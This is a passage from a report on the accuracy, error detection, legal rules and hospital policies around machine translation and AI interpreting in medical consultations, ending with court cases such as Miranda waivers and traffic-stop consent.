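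Accuracy scores are less reliable for some languages. Yoruba uses many accent marks, and *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation in Nigerian languages, found that a common score based on matching characters often rates Yoruba too low. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues scored machine translations of written medical summaries into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese against professional translations. The professionals had used AI for the first draft of the Arabic translation, so the Arabic scores partly reflect how closely the machine translations matched other machine output.

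Interpreters' accuracy may also vary by language. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, the Amharic interpreter made 9 linguistic errors and the app made 6. For a rare language, a clinic may have to choose between weaker software and an interpreter with less training than its Spanish interpreters.

### Who is speaking, and how

The software tends to handle the doctor's language better than the patient's. Feinberg and colleagues tested only what doctors say to patients, but an older study suggests that translation in the other direction was once much worse. In *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication*, Lee, Khoong and colleagues (2023) played short recorded phrases into three free phone apps in February 2021. From English, 68 to 84 percent of the Spanish translations and 62 to 76 percent of the Mandarin ones were acceptable. Into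 English, only 36 to 41 percent were acceptable for both languages. One app turned a question about blood transfusions into "During the operation, I was not mathematically." Every translation by the professional interpreters was acceptable.

Those apps are now obsolete, and their scores shouldn't count against current products. In the LingualAI study, both the patient's Spanish lines and the clinician's English lines came within the margin for meaning. But the pattern is still worth checking for in any new test, because a product tested only on doctors' English could mistranslate patients' symptoms.

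Accent matters even among people who all speak English. In *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people read out requests of 40 to 60 words, roughly half of them about health. Four freely available AI systems translated the requests into Portuguese text. Portuguese speakers answered questions about the content, and a bilingual person checked their answers and scored the translation. The original speakers then saw these results and rated how usable the translation was.

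| Speakers | Share rating the translation usable (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|
| White Americans | more than 66% |
| Black Americans | 49% |
| Native speakers of Hindi | 43% |

The bilingual checkers also scored translations of the Hindi speakers' English about 14 points lower on a 100-point scale than translations of white Americans' English. The speakers read aloud without hesitation in quiet rooms, so Attanasio and colleagues expect worse results in real use.

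The comprehension questions predicted the speakers' ratings better than any of the automatic scores did, so hospitals have good reason to include such questions in their own tests. The questions also show that readers can misunderstand a translation considered "usable". Among translations that speakers rated 4 or higher, the Portuguese readers answered about 91 percent of the questions correctly. The errors might involve minor details, such as the name of a hotel, or serious ones, such as an allergy.

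Natural speech poses difficulties that scripts leave out. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) cites research in which consultations through speech translation went best when people spoke fluently, in plain language and full sentences. Someone in pain often can't speak that way, although a doctor can learn to. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), cascade systems translated speech containing fillers and self-corrections far better than systems that translate directly from audio. A hospital could get more useful results by testing products on recordings of its own patients, with their consent, than by writing another script.

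### Vendors' own studies

Companies that sell AI interpreting have published better results, usually on measures they chose themselves. In *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study*, Heldenberg, the company's chief executive, reports that its product beat telephone interpreters by 25 percent in medical accuracy and made half as many errors. The test used 91 medical sentences written to resemble ordinary consultations. The Amharic results suggest that a machine could beat some telephone interpreters, but a buyer should ask how the company picked the interpreters for this test and who marked the answers.

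Boostlingo's *Measuring AI Interpreting Accuracy* has one clear advantage over most academic work, because 256 of its 308 utterances come from real medical interpreting sessions and only 52 from a session that professional interpreters staged. The company compared two of its own English–Spanish systems with a commercial competitor and an open model from Meta, and its own scored higher. It used only automatic scores and did not score human interpreters. Its better system averaged 87.3 on one of these scores, but a hospital can't work out from that average how many of the 308 utterances would have misled a doctor.

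In its announcement *New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be Measured* (2026), Boostlingo points out that the industry has no widely accepted standard for measuring accuracy, so buyers often rely on demonstrations and anecdotes. An independent group could help by testing several products and several certified interpreters on the same recordings of patients and publishing the number of clinically significant errors for each language.

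### Evidence of harm to patients

None of the 2026 comparisons followed patients to see whether a machine's mistakes harmed them. Feinberg and colleagues did not measure outcomes, and the tests of LingualAI and the wearables used scripts. In the Taiwanese study, the researchers translated the conversations after the visits, so the translations did not affect anyone's care. In these studies, a "clinically significant" error is one that a clinician or interpreter thought could matter.

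Many such errors would probably do no harm. A pharmacist may explain the dose again, or the patient may already know it. The count could understate the harm from others, for example if the doctor copies a wrong answer into the record and a colleague relies on it later.

There is better evidence that language barriers harm patients. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 review that pooled earlier studies and found that adults who didn't share a language with their clinicians were more likely to be readmitted to hospital or return to the emergency department. The difference was smaller when they had access to verified interpreting. These findings are a reason to take interpretation errors seriously and to avoid leaving patients without any interpretation, but they don't show whether using a given machine is better than having no interpretation.

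There is also little research on patients' experience of AI interpreting. Specialist Language Courses' *AI medical interpreters* describes a literature search that found no publications on patients' perspectives on AI interpreter services. The surgical study that Ortega led in Boston has since begun to fill that gap, though only with simulated consultations.

Small pilots are unlikely to show whether machine interpretation harms patients. If a hospital used a machine in 300 consultations and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 100. At that rate, a hospital with 26 interpreted appointments a day, as St James's in Dublin had in 2025, would see roughly one patient harmed every four days. Researchers could learn more from smaller groups by measuring something more common than injury, such as whether patients can repeat their instructions correctly or take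 the right dose the next day.

They would also need to include untrained helpers, since none of the 2026 comparisons tested a machine against a relative or a bilingual receptionist.

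## Whether people in the room notice an error

Most accuracy tests score each translation regardless of whether a doctor would have suspected a mistake and asked again, so they don't measure how many errors people would catch before acting on them.

Errors are hard to notice because each person can check only part of the exchange. A doctor who speaks no Spanish can see whether the phone has picked up their English correctly and judge whether the English that comes back makes sense, but can't compare it with what the patient said. The patient has the same problem in reverse. According to *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026), current systems also have no systematic way of handling uncertainty, so the listener gets no sign when a translation is uncertain.

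The main remaining warning sign is that a translation sounds odd. A doctor who hears "liberty disease", a phrase produced by one of the devices that Anisman and colleagues tested, will probably stop and ask what it means. A missing "not" in an instruction is harder to notice because the result still sounds like a normal instruction.

People don't always notice a translation error, even when it makes the sentence odd. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and used them to choose between pictures of places. One faulty translation began "Look at a bristle instrument", for a sentence about a string instrument. Visitors with no Spanish did not rate such clumsy sentences as worse than correct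 ones, although English speakers in an earlier check had spotted the problem from the English alone. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the test could have missed a small effect. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not changes in meaning. Errors made no clear difference to visitors' confidence in their choices. A doctor should do better, because medical knowledge helps in judging whether an answer is plausible, but it helps much less when the wrong answer is plausible.

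### How people repaired conversations in Geneva

The most detailed study of real consultations took place at the Geneva University Hospitals, where 14 doctors, nurses and other staff tried voice translation in 60 primary care consultations. The results came out in 2024 and the software is out of date, but people's habits have probably changed less. Staff chose the consultations themselves and were asked to avoid consent and emotionally charged subjects. They stopped using one device after four failures. In 52 consultations they used the voice mode of Microsoft Translator, in 13 languages.

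A researcher watched 15 of the consultations. Speakers checked the phone to see whether it had recognized their words, then often watched the other person's face while the translation played. A furrowed brow or a laugh showed that something had gone wrong, and people generally rephrased or asked for clarification. Occasionally a listener let a poor translation pass because the overall meaning seemed clear.

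Conversations went best when staff showed the patient how the app worked, took their time, used short turns and simple words, and wrote down numbers and the names of medicines. They went worse when people hesitated, rushed or spoke before the microphone was on. The app turned questions marked only by intonation, such as "You don't have hypertension?", into statements. The app also had trouble with a Spanish speaker who had picked up the French word *rendez-vous* for an appointment, and with speakers of Maghrebi Arabic. In two of the observed consultations, staff called an interpreter. Both patients could not read, were visibly upset, and struggled to remember to tap the microphone.

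Staff said they had achieved their goals in 43 of the 52 consultations, but they thought that both sides had understood each other well enough in only 34. So in at least nine, they reported meeting their goals despite doubts about whether they and the patient had understood each other. These figures are the staff's own impressions, and nobody systematically checked the translations against what people had said, so an error that no one noticed would have counted as good communication. Feinberg and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on voice translation, much of which relied on users' reports of their own satisfaction.

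Later reviews add little about live conversation. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* found that clinicians used Google Translate for tasks such as history-taking, but found no evidence of an AI application that could replicate an interpreter in the room. *Older Migrant Patients and Health Care Professionals' Experiences With Digital Translation Tools* reports that some staff were embarrassed at not knowing how to use an app in front of patients. Nurses also thought such apps were unsuitable for people with confusion or dementia. With those patients, a strange answer could come from the illness or the machine, so it is a much less useful sign of a machine error.

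The nearest thing to a count of noticed errors comes from outside medicine. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) describes recorded video calls in which people spoke different languages and read live machine translations. In 14 two-person calls, annotators marked 222 misunderstandings, probably counting some twice because two people annotated most of the calls. The speakers seemed to be aware of 57 percent, for example because they repeated something or asked what the other person meant. Translation errors caused just over a third. The rest came from delays, technical faults and confusion that happens in any language.

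Speakers were aware of 64 percent of the misunderstandings in calls that included a Czech speaker, but only 47 percent in other calls. Čechovič and colleagues suspect this is because many of the Czech calls were between a professor and his students, who knew what to expect from each other. A doctor and a new patient know much less about each other. Participants also complained that the software garbled the phrases people use to manage a conversation, such as asking who should speak first. This makes misunderstandings harder to clear up, because requests for clarification have to go through the same software.

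### Reading the screen

Many apps display a transcript of what the speaker said, which the speaker can check. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* describes a test in early 2023 in which interpreters and bilingual clinicians used Google Translate to act out a child's visit for fever and a respiratory infection. When the transcript was wrong, the speaker stopped and tried again, up to twice.

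| Language | Passages misinterpreted, out of 109 | Caught on screen | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| French | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Urdu | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Arabic | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 5 | 3 |

Across the five languages, speakers caught 55 of 89 misinterpretations and corrected 39. They could see on the screen when the app had misheard them, as when "little one" became "Italy won," but not when it had mistranslated them. The app transcribed a French sentence about a congested child correctly, then translated it as "he is really pissed off." In Urdu, two or three spare diapers became "between one and 2000 diapers." A doctor would question both translations. But most of the Spanish errors that the screen didn't reveal involved *si*, which the app could take as "if" or "yes", and a doctor might see nothing strange in the result.

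Real patients would probably catch fewer errors. The people playing the caregivers were professional interpreters, who could read the screen easily and were looking for mistakes. A patient who has forgotten their glasses, or who never learned to read, has to rely on the spoken translation.

### Translating it back

A doctor who can't read Spanish can also check a translation with back-translation, which takes one tap in many apps. If the result doesn't match what the doctor said, that is a good reason to stop. But the second translation can hide an error in the first or add a new one, as it can in accuracy studies.

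Suppose the patient uses *fatiga* to mean shortness of breath. The doctor asks whether she gets tired, the software translates this as *¿Le da fatiga?*, and she answers about her breathing. The back-translation reads "Do you get tired?", so the doctor sees nothing wrong. If the doctor asks about shortness of breath instead, the same Spanish question is a good translation for this patient, but the back-translation may still read "Do you get tired?", and the doctor then rejects it.

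Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested back-translation with doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether to give patients each of Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions. Thirty-five doctors saw back-translations, and another 30 saw a quality label produced by software. The translation of one sentence, about the doses of two antibiotics, could have caused serious harm. Of the doctors with back-translations, 94 percent refused to give it to a patient, compared with 53 percent of those with labels. But only 31 percent of the back-translation group refused a faulty warning about ibuprofen and aspirin, which the researchers rated a milder risk. Overall, back-translation did not improve the doctors' decisions on a measure that also took their confidence into account.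 The doctors who saw back-translations probably rejected too many good translations.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids for judging translations. The 72 participants, English speakers with little or no Spanish, each saw 20 translated sentences of COVID-19 guidance, half of which needed correction. They judged each sentence first without help, then again with one of the aids.

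| Aid | Bad translations flagged | Good translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 73% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 55% | 75% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 81% |
| Written explanation from a language model | 68% | 71% |
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 69% | 85% |

Without help, people flagged about half of the bad translations, roughly what they would have flagged by guessing. Back-translation helped, but it also misled some of them. Before seeing the English back-translation, people in that group correctly flagged bad translations 91 times, but they withdrew 16 of those flags after seeing it.

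Back-translation is also a poor measure of how much meaning a patient has lost. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which it preserved only 36 to 76 percent of the original meaning for some non-European languages. Some of that loss may have occurred in the translation back into English. These tests all used written text, which people could study at their own pace. During a consultation, a doctor would have to read a second English sentence after each turn while watching the patient's face.

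### Scores and automatic warnings

The quality labels in Mehandru and colleagues' study came from a program that estimates how good a translation is without a correct one for comparison. They showed doctors whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Doctors made better decisions overall with these labels than without them. But bilingual doctors had judged nine of the translations to be at least moderately risky, and the program gave two of these its best label, five its middle one and only two a clear warning. Developers train such programs to score general quality, so a wrong dose in an otherwise good sentence may barely lower the score.

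Highlighting suspect words gave little help to the people in Ki and colleagues' study, because the highlights were on Spanish words they couldn't read. A warning has to describe the possible error in the listener's own language, such as "this could mean tired or short of breath."

Software could also follow the conversation and point out when people seem to misunderstand each other. Čechovič and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old. By their counts, it found 122 of 259 misunderstandings (47 percent), and 122 of its 158 alerts (77 percent) were right, though they report the two percentages the other way round. A newer model may well do better. However, this one worked after the calls, from English translations that people had revised, which a live system wouldn't have.

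### Asking the patient to repeat it

Teach-back, in which patients repeat instructions in their own words, has an advantage over back-translation because it tests what the patient understood. If the doctor says "every six hours" and the machine says "every four," the patient will repeat "every four." The doctor will hear the mistake unless the machine makes another one when it translates the reply. Asking "Do you understand?" is a much weaker check, since a patient can honestly say yes after hearing the wrong instruction.

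Kokorelias and colleagues recommend teach-back but cite no test of it with a machine interpreter. Some indirect evidence suggests that specific questions help. They were the most effective aid in Ki and colleagues' study, although software answered them. In Attanasio and colleagues' study, the English speakers rated the translations before and after seeing the Portuguese readers' results and the bilingual checker's score. Average ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5 among white Americans and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers. Both groups had been too optimistic before they learned what the Portuguese readers had understood, though the checker's score may account for part of the change.

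Doctors should therefore ask for details, such as which tablet, how many and when. The patient can answer without the machine by pointing to the box or holding up fingers. A mistranslation of *fatiga* could still go unnoticed in an ordinary repeat-back, because "I'll call if I get tired" sounds like a sensible answer. Asking the patient to show what *fatiga* feels like would probably expose the confusion.

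Doctors can similarly check the patient's account by summarizing it and asking for corrections. This is less reliable because a frightened or polite patient may agree even if the summary is wrong.

### The chance that an error gets through

A small error rate adds up over a consultation. Let $p$ be the chance that an explanation contains a clinically significant error, $d$ the chance that someone notices it, and $n$ the number of explanations. Each explanation then has a chance of $p(1-d)$ of containing an unnoticed error. If the explanations are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed error in the visit is

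$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

The table shows the results for ten explanations, using the error rates from Feinberg and colleagues' test. The middle column assumes that people notice half the errors, and the columns on either side show how much the results depend on that assumption.

| Who interprets | Error rate $p$ | No errors noticed ($d=0$) | Half noticed ($d=0.5$) | Nine in ten noticed ($d=0.9$) |
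|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreters | 4.8% | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| Google Translate, Spanish and Vietnamese | 14.3% | 79% | 52% | 13% |
| Google Translate, other four languages | 42.9% | more than 99% | 91% | 35% |

None of these studies measured $d$ in medical consultations. The closest available figure is the 57 percent from Čechovič and colleagues' video calls, but it covers misunderstandings of every kind. Using it for $d$ would lower the 52 percent to 47. For the app to match the interpreters' 22 percent, people would have to notice about 83 percent of its errors in Spanish and Vietnamese, and 94 percent in the other four languages.

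Real errors are not independent, because a patient whose dialect the software handles badly may have many in one visit while the next patient has none. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the chance that a visit contains any unnoticed error, but an affected visit may contain several. The chance of noticing an error, $d$, also varies. People catch nonsense more easily than a missing "not," so $d$ is probably low for some of the most dangerous mistakes. People can't always fix the errors they notice. In the Urdu test, speakers caught 11 misinterpretations on screen and managed to correct only four.

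### When the error reaches the medical record

An error that nobody notices during a visit can remain in the clinical notes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested two AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits in which a human interpreter made 20 scripted errors. Eleven reached one product's notes and 12 reached the other's.

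Errors in the patient's speech were the most likely to get through, with 8 of 10 reaching one product's notes and all 10 reaching the other's. For the clinician's speech, the figures were 3 and 2 of 10. In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter left out the black stools. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. (Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like this as interpreter errors that had carried over. Without them, the totals are 9 and 11.)

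The low figures for the clinician's speech are less reassuring than they look because they leave out errors that reached the patient but not the notes. When the interpreter changed "every six hours" to "every four" for Tylenol, the patient heard four, but both notes said six, so the researchers did not count the error as carried over. One note also included a ten-day limit on a steroid cream, which the interpreter had never passed on to the patient. A colleague reading either note would have no reason to ask what the patient had been told.

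The test was small, and the products date from August 2025. The interpreting errors were also human, but a machine interpreter's wrong English would probably reach the notes much the same way. One scribe recorded wheezing and a yellow crust that the interpreter had left out, presumably because it picked them up from the Spanish. A scribe could do the same with a machine interpreter if it had the original sound, and could warn the doctor that the two versions differed. If it received only the machine's English transcript, it couldn't recover anything the interpreter had left out. If the scribe and the interpreter used the same speech recognizer, both might mishear the same word. Checking the note from memory wouldn't help the doctor either, because they would remember the same wrong English.

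## Health care: the law and hospital policies

In the United States, the main law on interpreting in health care is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. It prohibits discrimination based on national origin in health programs that receive federal money, and failing to communicate with patients who speak little English can count as such discrimination. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that the law applies to virtually every organization in the health system, including hospitals, clinics and insurers.

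The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the detailed duties in a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.201 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). When a patient needs interpretation, a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge. The regulation defines a qualified interpreter as someone who has demonstrated skill in both languages, follows interpreters' ethical principles, and can interpret without changes, omissions or additions while preserving the speaker's tone and emotion.

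Machines come up in a separate clause, on translation. A hospital can use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it in any of three cases:

1. The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
2. Accuracy is essential.
3. The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most of what a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis or a drug would meet at least one of these conditions.

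### Why the clause doesn't fit live speech

The clause works well for documents. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70 percent of patients speak Spanish, an interpreter corrects each machine-drafted discharge summary before the family receives it. But interpreting happens live, as Haynes points out, so no one has time to review a sentence before the patient hears it.

The clause sets no deadline for the review, so a hospital could record a conversation and have a translator check it the next day. If a nurse uses an app to explain how much insulin to inject and the app gets the dose wrong, the patient may have injected the wrong dose twice before the translator finds the error.

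A later review may also miss errors if the translator sees only text. If the speech recognizer drops the *No* from the start of a patient's answer, the transcript still looks normal and the translation matches it. The translator would need the recording to find the mistake, and many hospitals would hesitate to store recordings of consultations.

The regulation defines machine translation as "text based," which leaves unclear whether the clause covers speech. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the regulation, stated in the explanatory preamble published with it in May 2024 that the definition includes automated translation of speech. This reading is easier to apply to a cascade system, which translates text in its middle step, than to a direct system, which has no written stage. Companies have since begun to sell direct systems, and a vendor could argue that they fall outside the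 clause, though the hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter.

### Emergencies

In the preamble, OCR also allowed for emergencies. If a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it "may be reasonable" to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. OCR required the check because communication and understanding are important in health care.

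OCR presented later review as an answer to urgent situations. It would have had no reason to do so if later review were enough for any appointment, so this allowance undermines the argument that a hospital can always review a conversation later.

In December 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) repeated the paramedic example in a letter to health organizations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). The rest of the letter discusses machine translation mainly for documents. According to a footnote, the letter doesn't bind the public and only explains how HHS understands the law.

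The regulation treats untrained helpers in a similar way, but the limits on them are in its binding text.

| Who or what interprets | Ordinary visit | Emergency with no qualified interpreter available |
|---|---|---|
| Adult accompanying the patient | Only if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present, the adult agrees, staff document it and it is appropriate | Temporarily, until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or adds to what people said |
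| Child | Not allowed | Temporarily, on the same condition |
| Machine, for critical, complex or accuracy-dependent content | Only with review by a qualified human translator | May be reasonable, with a human check as soon as practicable (preamble and letter only) |
| Machine, for other content | Allowed without review, but OCR advises warning the patient of possible errors | Same |

The duty to offer a qualified interpreter applies throughout. In effect, the regulation makes a human interpreter the standard, classifies machine translation by risk, and allows a machine when the alternative is no interpretation at all. It doesn't rank relatives against machines, so a paramedic who has both a patient's bilingual son and a translation app gets no guidance on which to use.

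### Competing readings

Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to a machine interpreter in an ordinary consultation. Youdelman and de Kervor, writing for the National Health Law Program, a patient advocacy group, take the strict view that the review requirement covers machine translation of both speech and text. Since nobody can review live speech in advance, a hospital that followed this reading would keep unsupervised machines out of most clinical conversations.

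Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, written for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, finds that the federal framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. Nguyen thinks HHS has added to the ambiguity by giving varying opinions. In the May 2024 preamble, OCR declined to require human review of every machine translation or to make hospitals tell patients about its use. The December letter allowed later review in emergencies and called for warnings, but the preamble had already allowed the first and advised the second, so the two documents differ less than this contrast suggests. Nguyen concludes that AI can't in practice replace a qualified human where the law requires meaningful access.

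The December letter does not outright ban AI as a substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal and consent conversations, although Haynes reports that HHS has ruled it out. Haynes also describes federal guidance as flexible about administrative uses. That is true of the review requirement, but the duty to offer a qualified interpreter has no exception for administrative conversations, and Youdelman and de Kervor say patients are entitled to help with scheduling an appointment.

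The strict reading seems better for conversations about diagnosis, treatment or consent because it follows OCR's own account of the clause. However, that account is in a preamble, and a court could give it less weight than the words "text based." The harder case is a patient who turns down the interpreter and asks for the app. Patients don't have to accept language help, so the hospital has met its duty by offering it, but the review clause has no exception for patients' preferences.

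Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, also says that the federal rules require a human to be involved but don't define a "critical" conversation, so each hospital decides for itself. OCR judges complaints case by case, giving substantial weight to the importance of the communication, so a hospital may not learn whether its policy was lawful until a patient complains.

### Whether the rule still stands

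The language requirements were still in force in the second half of 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only those that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS confirmed that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. The text of the regulation dated July 20, 2026 contains all the clauses described above.

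Legal protection for patients who need interpreters has weakened. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced an end to disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers all programs that receive federal money. This was liability for policies that harm a group without any intent to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the change took effect immediately and applies only to Title VI. Patients have been unable to sue on this ground since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, but until the change they could still complain to HHS. A hospital that replaces interpreters with an app to save money probably doesn't intend to discriminate, so section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act now matters more.

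Federal policy could change further. President Trump made English the official language by executive order in 2025, and the administration's AI plan favors deregulation but sets no standard for AI interpreting. *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is taking comments until January 11 on a memo about the language of federal agency business, a narrower subject than hospital care.

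### State laws and bills

States have mostly dealt with disclosure. Nguyen describes a Texas law that requires notice when AI is used in health services or treatment, and a California law, AB 3030, that requires AI communications to carry a disclaimer if no human has reviewed them. Neither law guarantees an accurate translation.

Another California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a "qualified interpreter," so even very good software could not qualify on its own. That is the version Nguyen describes, which was before the state senate in May 2026. But the bill is mainly about state agencies, according to *AB 1242*, an August 2026 summary by the legislative tracker GovBuddy, so a private hospital might not have to follow it. It is also unclear what would count as human review. A bilingual employee who listens to the whole conversation would presumably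 be enough, but it is less clear whether someone who reads the transcript that evening would be.

GovBuddy's *AB 843* describes a bill that would require California's health plans and insurers to offer qualified interpreters to members who need them. Such a state requirement would matter more if the federal rule weakened.

### Privacy rules

Privacy law may prevent US hospitals from using some translation tools, however accurate they are. HIPAA, the federal law on health information, generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patients' information for it. Haynes reports that Google doesn't sign such contracts for its free Google Translate app and Apple doesn't sign them for Apple Translate or the translation features of AirPods. Hospitals can build compliant tools on Google's or Microsoft's cloud services if they configure those services properly.

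Much of the 2026 accuracy research therefore tested consumer products that a US hospital could not easily use lawfully with real patients. Staff may use them anyway, because the products are free and already on their phones.

Vendors of medical products advertise their compliance. No Barrier, whose AI interpreter the surgical patients in Boston tried, describes its product as compliant with both HIPAA and the Affordable Care Act. The claim about the Affordable Care Act is hard to evaluate for software alone, because the main duties fall on the hospital. Use of the same app could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether a clinic offers every patient an interpreter.

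### What US health organizations allow

The organizations in Haynes's case studies are more willing to use AI for writing than for conversation. Asian Health Services in Oakland, which serves more than 50,000 patients in 14 languages, uses it to draft forms and outreach material. Qualified multilingual staff review every draft, and people do all the interpreting. The Health Plan of San Joaquin, an insurer, divides the work the same way. It thinks AI could be useful for rare languages, where demand is too irregular to keep interpreters on staff, though software tends to be least accurate in those languages.

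Contra Costa Health requires human involvement in direct communication with patients, except in some emergencies. Its staff report dropped calls, outdated equipment and poor coverage at night. Some patients in the emergency and maternity departments speak languages that neither its own interpreters nor its telephone service can cover. Better equipment might fix the dropped calls, but it can't supply interpreters for those languages.

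Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centers in Northern California, is writing its rules before it buys a translation tool. A committee will vet vendors, define acceptable uses and clarify who is liable. One clinician summed up the principle as "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That is workable for a written translation, which a bilingual colleague can read first, but a doctor who signs a note based on a machine's account of what the patient said can't have that account checked in the same way.

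The results so far are also for written text. In an evaluation by Jaide Health, which supplies the software at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, the hospital's interpreters rated more than 99 percent of Spanish discharge summaries medically acceptable. This is encouraging for Spanish documents, even though the company was evaluating its own software, but it is little evidence of how well machines interpret conversation.

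These cautious policies may not be typical. By early 2026 No Barrier had deployed its machine interpreter at more than 150 sites in 12 states, including community health centers, according to company information that Haynes collected. The company says its product can transfer a conversation to a human interpreter. Whether that satisfies the review clause depends on how often it does so and whether anyone checks the conversations it handles alone.

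### Australia, England and Ireland

The largest hospital trial of live machine interpreting in this report is in Melbourne, where Monash Health, a public health service with more than 50 locations, is developing and testing a tool with the health AI company Heidi. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in June that the tool would initially cover 10 commonly spoken languages in consultations and inpatient care. About 45 percent of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home.

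Staff are using the tool in real clinical settings, which most accuracy studies have avoided. Professional interpreters remain available, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations. As Lagonsin describes it, this arrangement is more permissive than the Californian policies because it lets a machine interpret everyday clinical talk without requiring a person to review it. It relies on staff to recognize when an everyday conversation has become complex.

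The June report contains no results. Who measures them will matter, because Monash is helping to build the product it is evaluating, and Heidi gains a large public hospital system as a reference customer if the trial goes well. If outside interpreters counted the clinically significant errors in each of the 10 languages, the results would be more convincing than staff satisfaction. Monash could also record how often staff switched to a human interpreter and why, which no study of simulated consultations can show.

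Most use of machine translation in England's health service has had no formal policy behind it. However, the Hillingdon Hospitals in London have openly adopted a tool called CardMedic, according to the NHS's *Additional translation tool supports better patient care*. It offers thousands of prepared exchanges in more than 50 languages, and live translation for conversations these don't cover. The hospitals can check the prepared phrases before anyone uses them, but they can't do this with live translation, which is also a problem in the United States.

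Hillingdon's patients can still book an in-person interpreter, and the notice directs them to the hospitals' patient advice service. In the United States, the hospital has to offer an interpreter. The difference matters most to patients who speak little English, since they may not know that they can ask for an interpreter or how to ask.

St James's Hospital in Dublin is buying first for the situations in which waiting is hardest. It asked vendors for a tool for urgent communication and quick questions about medical history. The urgent uses resemble OCR's paramedic example, but the history questions would often require human review under the US rule, because even a quick question about allergies or current medicines has to be translated accurately.

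## Courts: documented errors and the rules on machines

Courts often depend on exact wording even more than hospitals do. If a witness says that a man was holding a knife and the jury hears that he owned one, the jury is weighing different evidence. An appeals court may never discover the error, since the transcript often contains only the interpretation.

A guilty plea is valid only if the defendant knows which rights they are giving up, and the same is true of a suspect's agreement to answer police questions without a lawyer. NAJIT's *Miranda Warnings Translations* cites a 1978 federal appeals ruling that a suspect can't waive these rights after hearing them in a language they don't understand. Elder's *Ajay (Ajay) v. State* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 Nevada ruling that rejected a waiver because police had explained the rights only in English to someone with limited English. In an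 analysis of 460 court opinions that NAJIT cites, police had used only English with such suspects in 36 percent of the cases. One officer in Nevada reported using Google Translate.

In June 2026, a federal judge in Michigan considered an AI-generated transcript in which a suspect told detectives, "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?", according to *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026). Police have to stop an interview after a clear request for a lawyer, but not after a question like this one. *AI Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that the judge refused to exclude the interview. The conversation was in English, but a cascade system also begins by recognizing speech, so it could make the same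 kind of error. If the man had spoken Spanish through a machine and the police had kept only its English output, the judge could not have checked that output against the man's own words.

### "Can I search the car?"

Several US rulings on machine interpreting come from traffic stops. Police can search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, but prosecutors have to prove that the driver agreed freely. The software in these cases is now old, but it is still difficult to prove what a driver understood.

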